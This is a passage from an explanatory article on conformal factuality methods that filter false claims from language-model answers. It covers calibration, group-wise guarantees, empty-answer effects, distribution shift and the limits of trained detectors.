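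Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. For Google search queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For math problems, removing a tenth had about the same effect.

A claim counts as "true" here if it was labeled true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims on Google and treated unverifiable ones as errors. A true claim that the labelers couldn't confirm can therefore raise the threshold and cause more false rejections later. The labels can follow a closed-world rule even if the filter never looks anything up.

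A lookup in a correct allowlist fits the same framework, with a score of 1 for listed claims and 0 for all others. If at least 90 of the 99 calibration answers contain no errors, the model already meets the 90% target without a filter, so the threshold is −1 and the method keeps every claim. Otherwise the threshold is 0 and the method keeps only listed claims. Every claim it keeps is then true, which is a stronger guarantee than 90%, but it also removes every true claim that isn't on the list.

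### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over all questions. If 80% of questions are about common drugs and the rest are about rare ones, the method can reach 90% overall when 96% of filtered answers about common drugs contain no false claims but just 66% of those about rare drugs do. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this pattern in biographies, where the original method's error rate varied with the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. The paper extends the method so that the guarantee holds separately for groups chosen in advance, such as ranges of page views. The extended filter keeps fewer claims about obscure people than the original, and more about famous ones.

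The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration answers, the true success rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used 25, the standard deviation was about nine points.

Empty answers count as successes too. Suppose the filter empties 50 of 100 answers and leaves a falsehood in 10 others. It has met the 90% target, but a fifth of the non-empty answers contain a falsehood. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures factuality on non-empty answers separately. In its tests on models supplied with reference texts, high targets often produced empty or uninformative output.

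Better scores reduce this loss. On medical questions with a 90% target, Cherian and colleagues raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% by learning how to combine four scores. They can also lower the target for an individual answer to keep more of its content, and show the user the lower probability. One answer about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its content at 90% but kept almost everything at 63%. Across their medical tests, the probabilities shown ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well.

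Other refinements deal with claims that depend on each other. If a filter removes the second step of a calculation, the third may no longer make sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to reasoning in which each remaining step must follow from what comes before it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this assumes correct information about how the steps depend on each other, which developers may not have. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates how the model generates answers instead of cutting claims out of finished ones.

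### When the questions change

The counting argument fails if new answers differ systematically from the calibration answers. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests this with a method that keeps the opening steps of a solution and stops before the first likely error. After calibration on arithmetic problems with a target risk of 5%, the method kept steps that contained an error in 14.8% of cases on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

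Changing the model can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, most clearly on math problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty because its scores could not separate the false claims from true ones.

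A hospital would face this problem if it calibrated a filter on questions about common painkillers and patients then began asking about a new drug. Recalibrating the filter on labeled answers to the new mix of questions would restore the guarantee, but until then the 90% has no basis. With an exact lookup, false rejections would rise because the list lacks the new drug, but false acceptances would not, as long as the entries stay correct.

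### Trained detectors make errors too

Bowen Xu also applies his argument about changing conditions to detectors. A model trained to filter out another model's errors must judge claims it has not seen before, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the model it checks.

This is an argument against certainty, and Xu accepts that detectors can reduce some kinds of error. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false and a detector catches 80 of those, 20 false claims reach the user, though the detector may also reject true claims. The argument applies to the learned matchers used with fact-check databases and to the scores in conformal factuality. It doesn't apply to exact lookup or to a solver's deductions, because neither generalizes from examples. It does apply when a language model translates an employee's question for the solver, because the model generalizes from examples.

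Xu also rejects answering only from memory. He argues that a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should not answer "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. A system limited to a plain list would have to give that answer unless someone had entered the product. Kalai's database includes a calculator for such cases, and a proof checker could derive the answer from the two stored facts.
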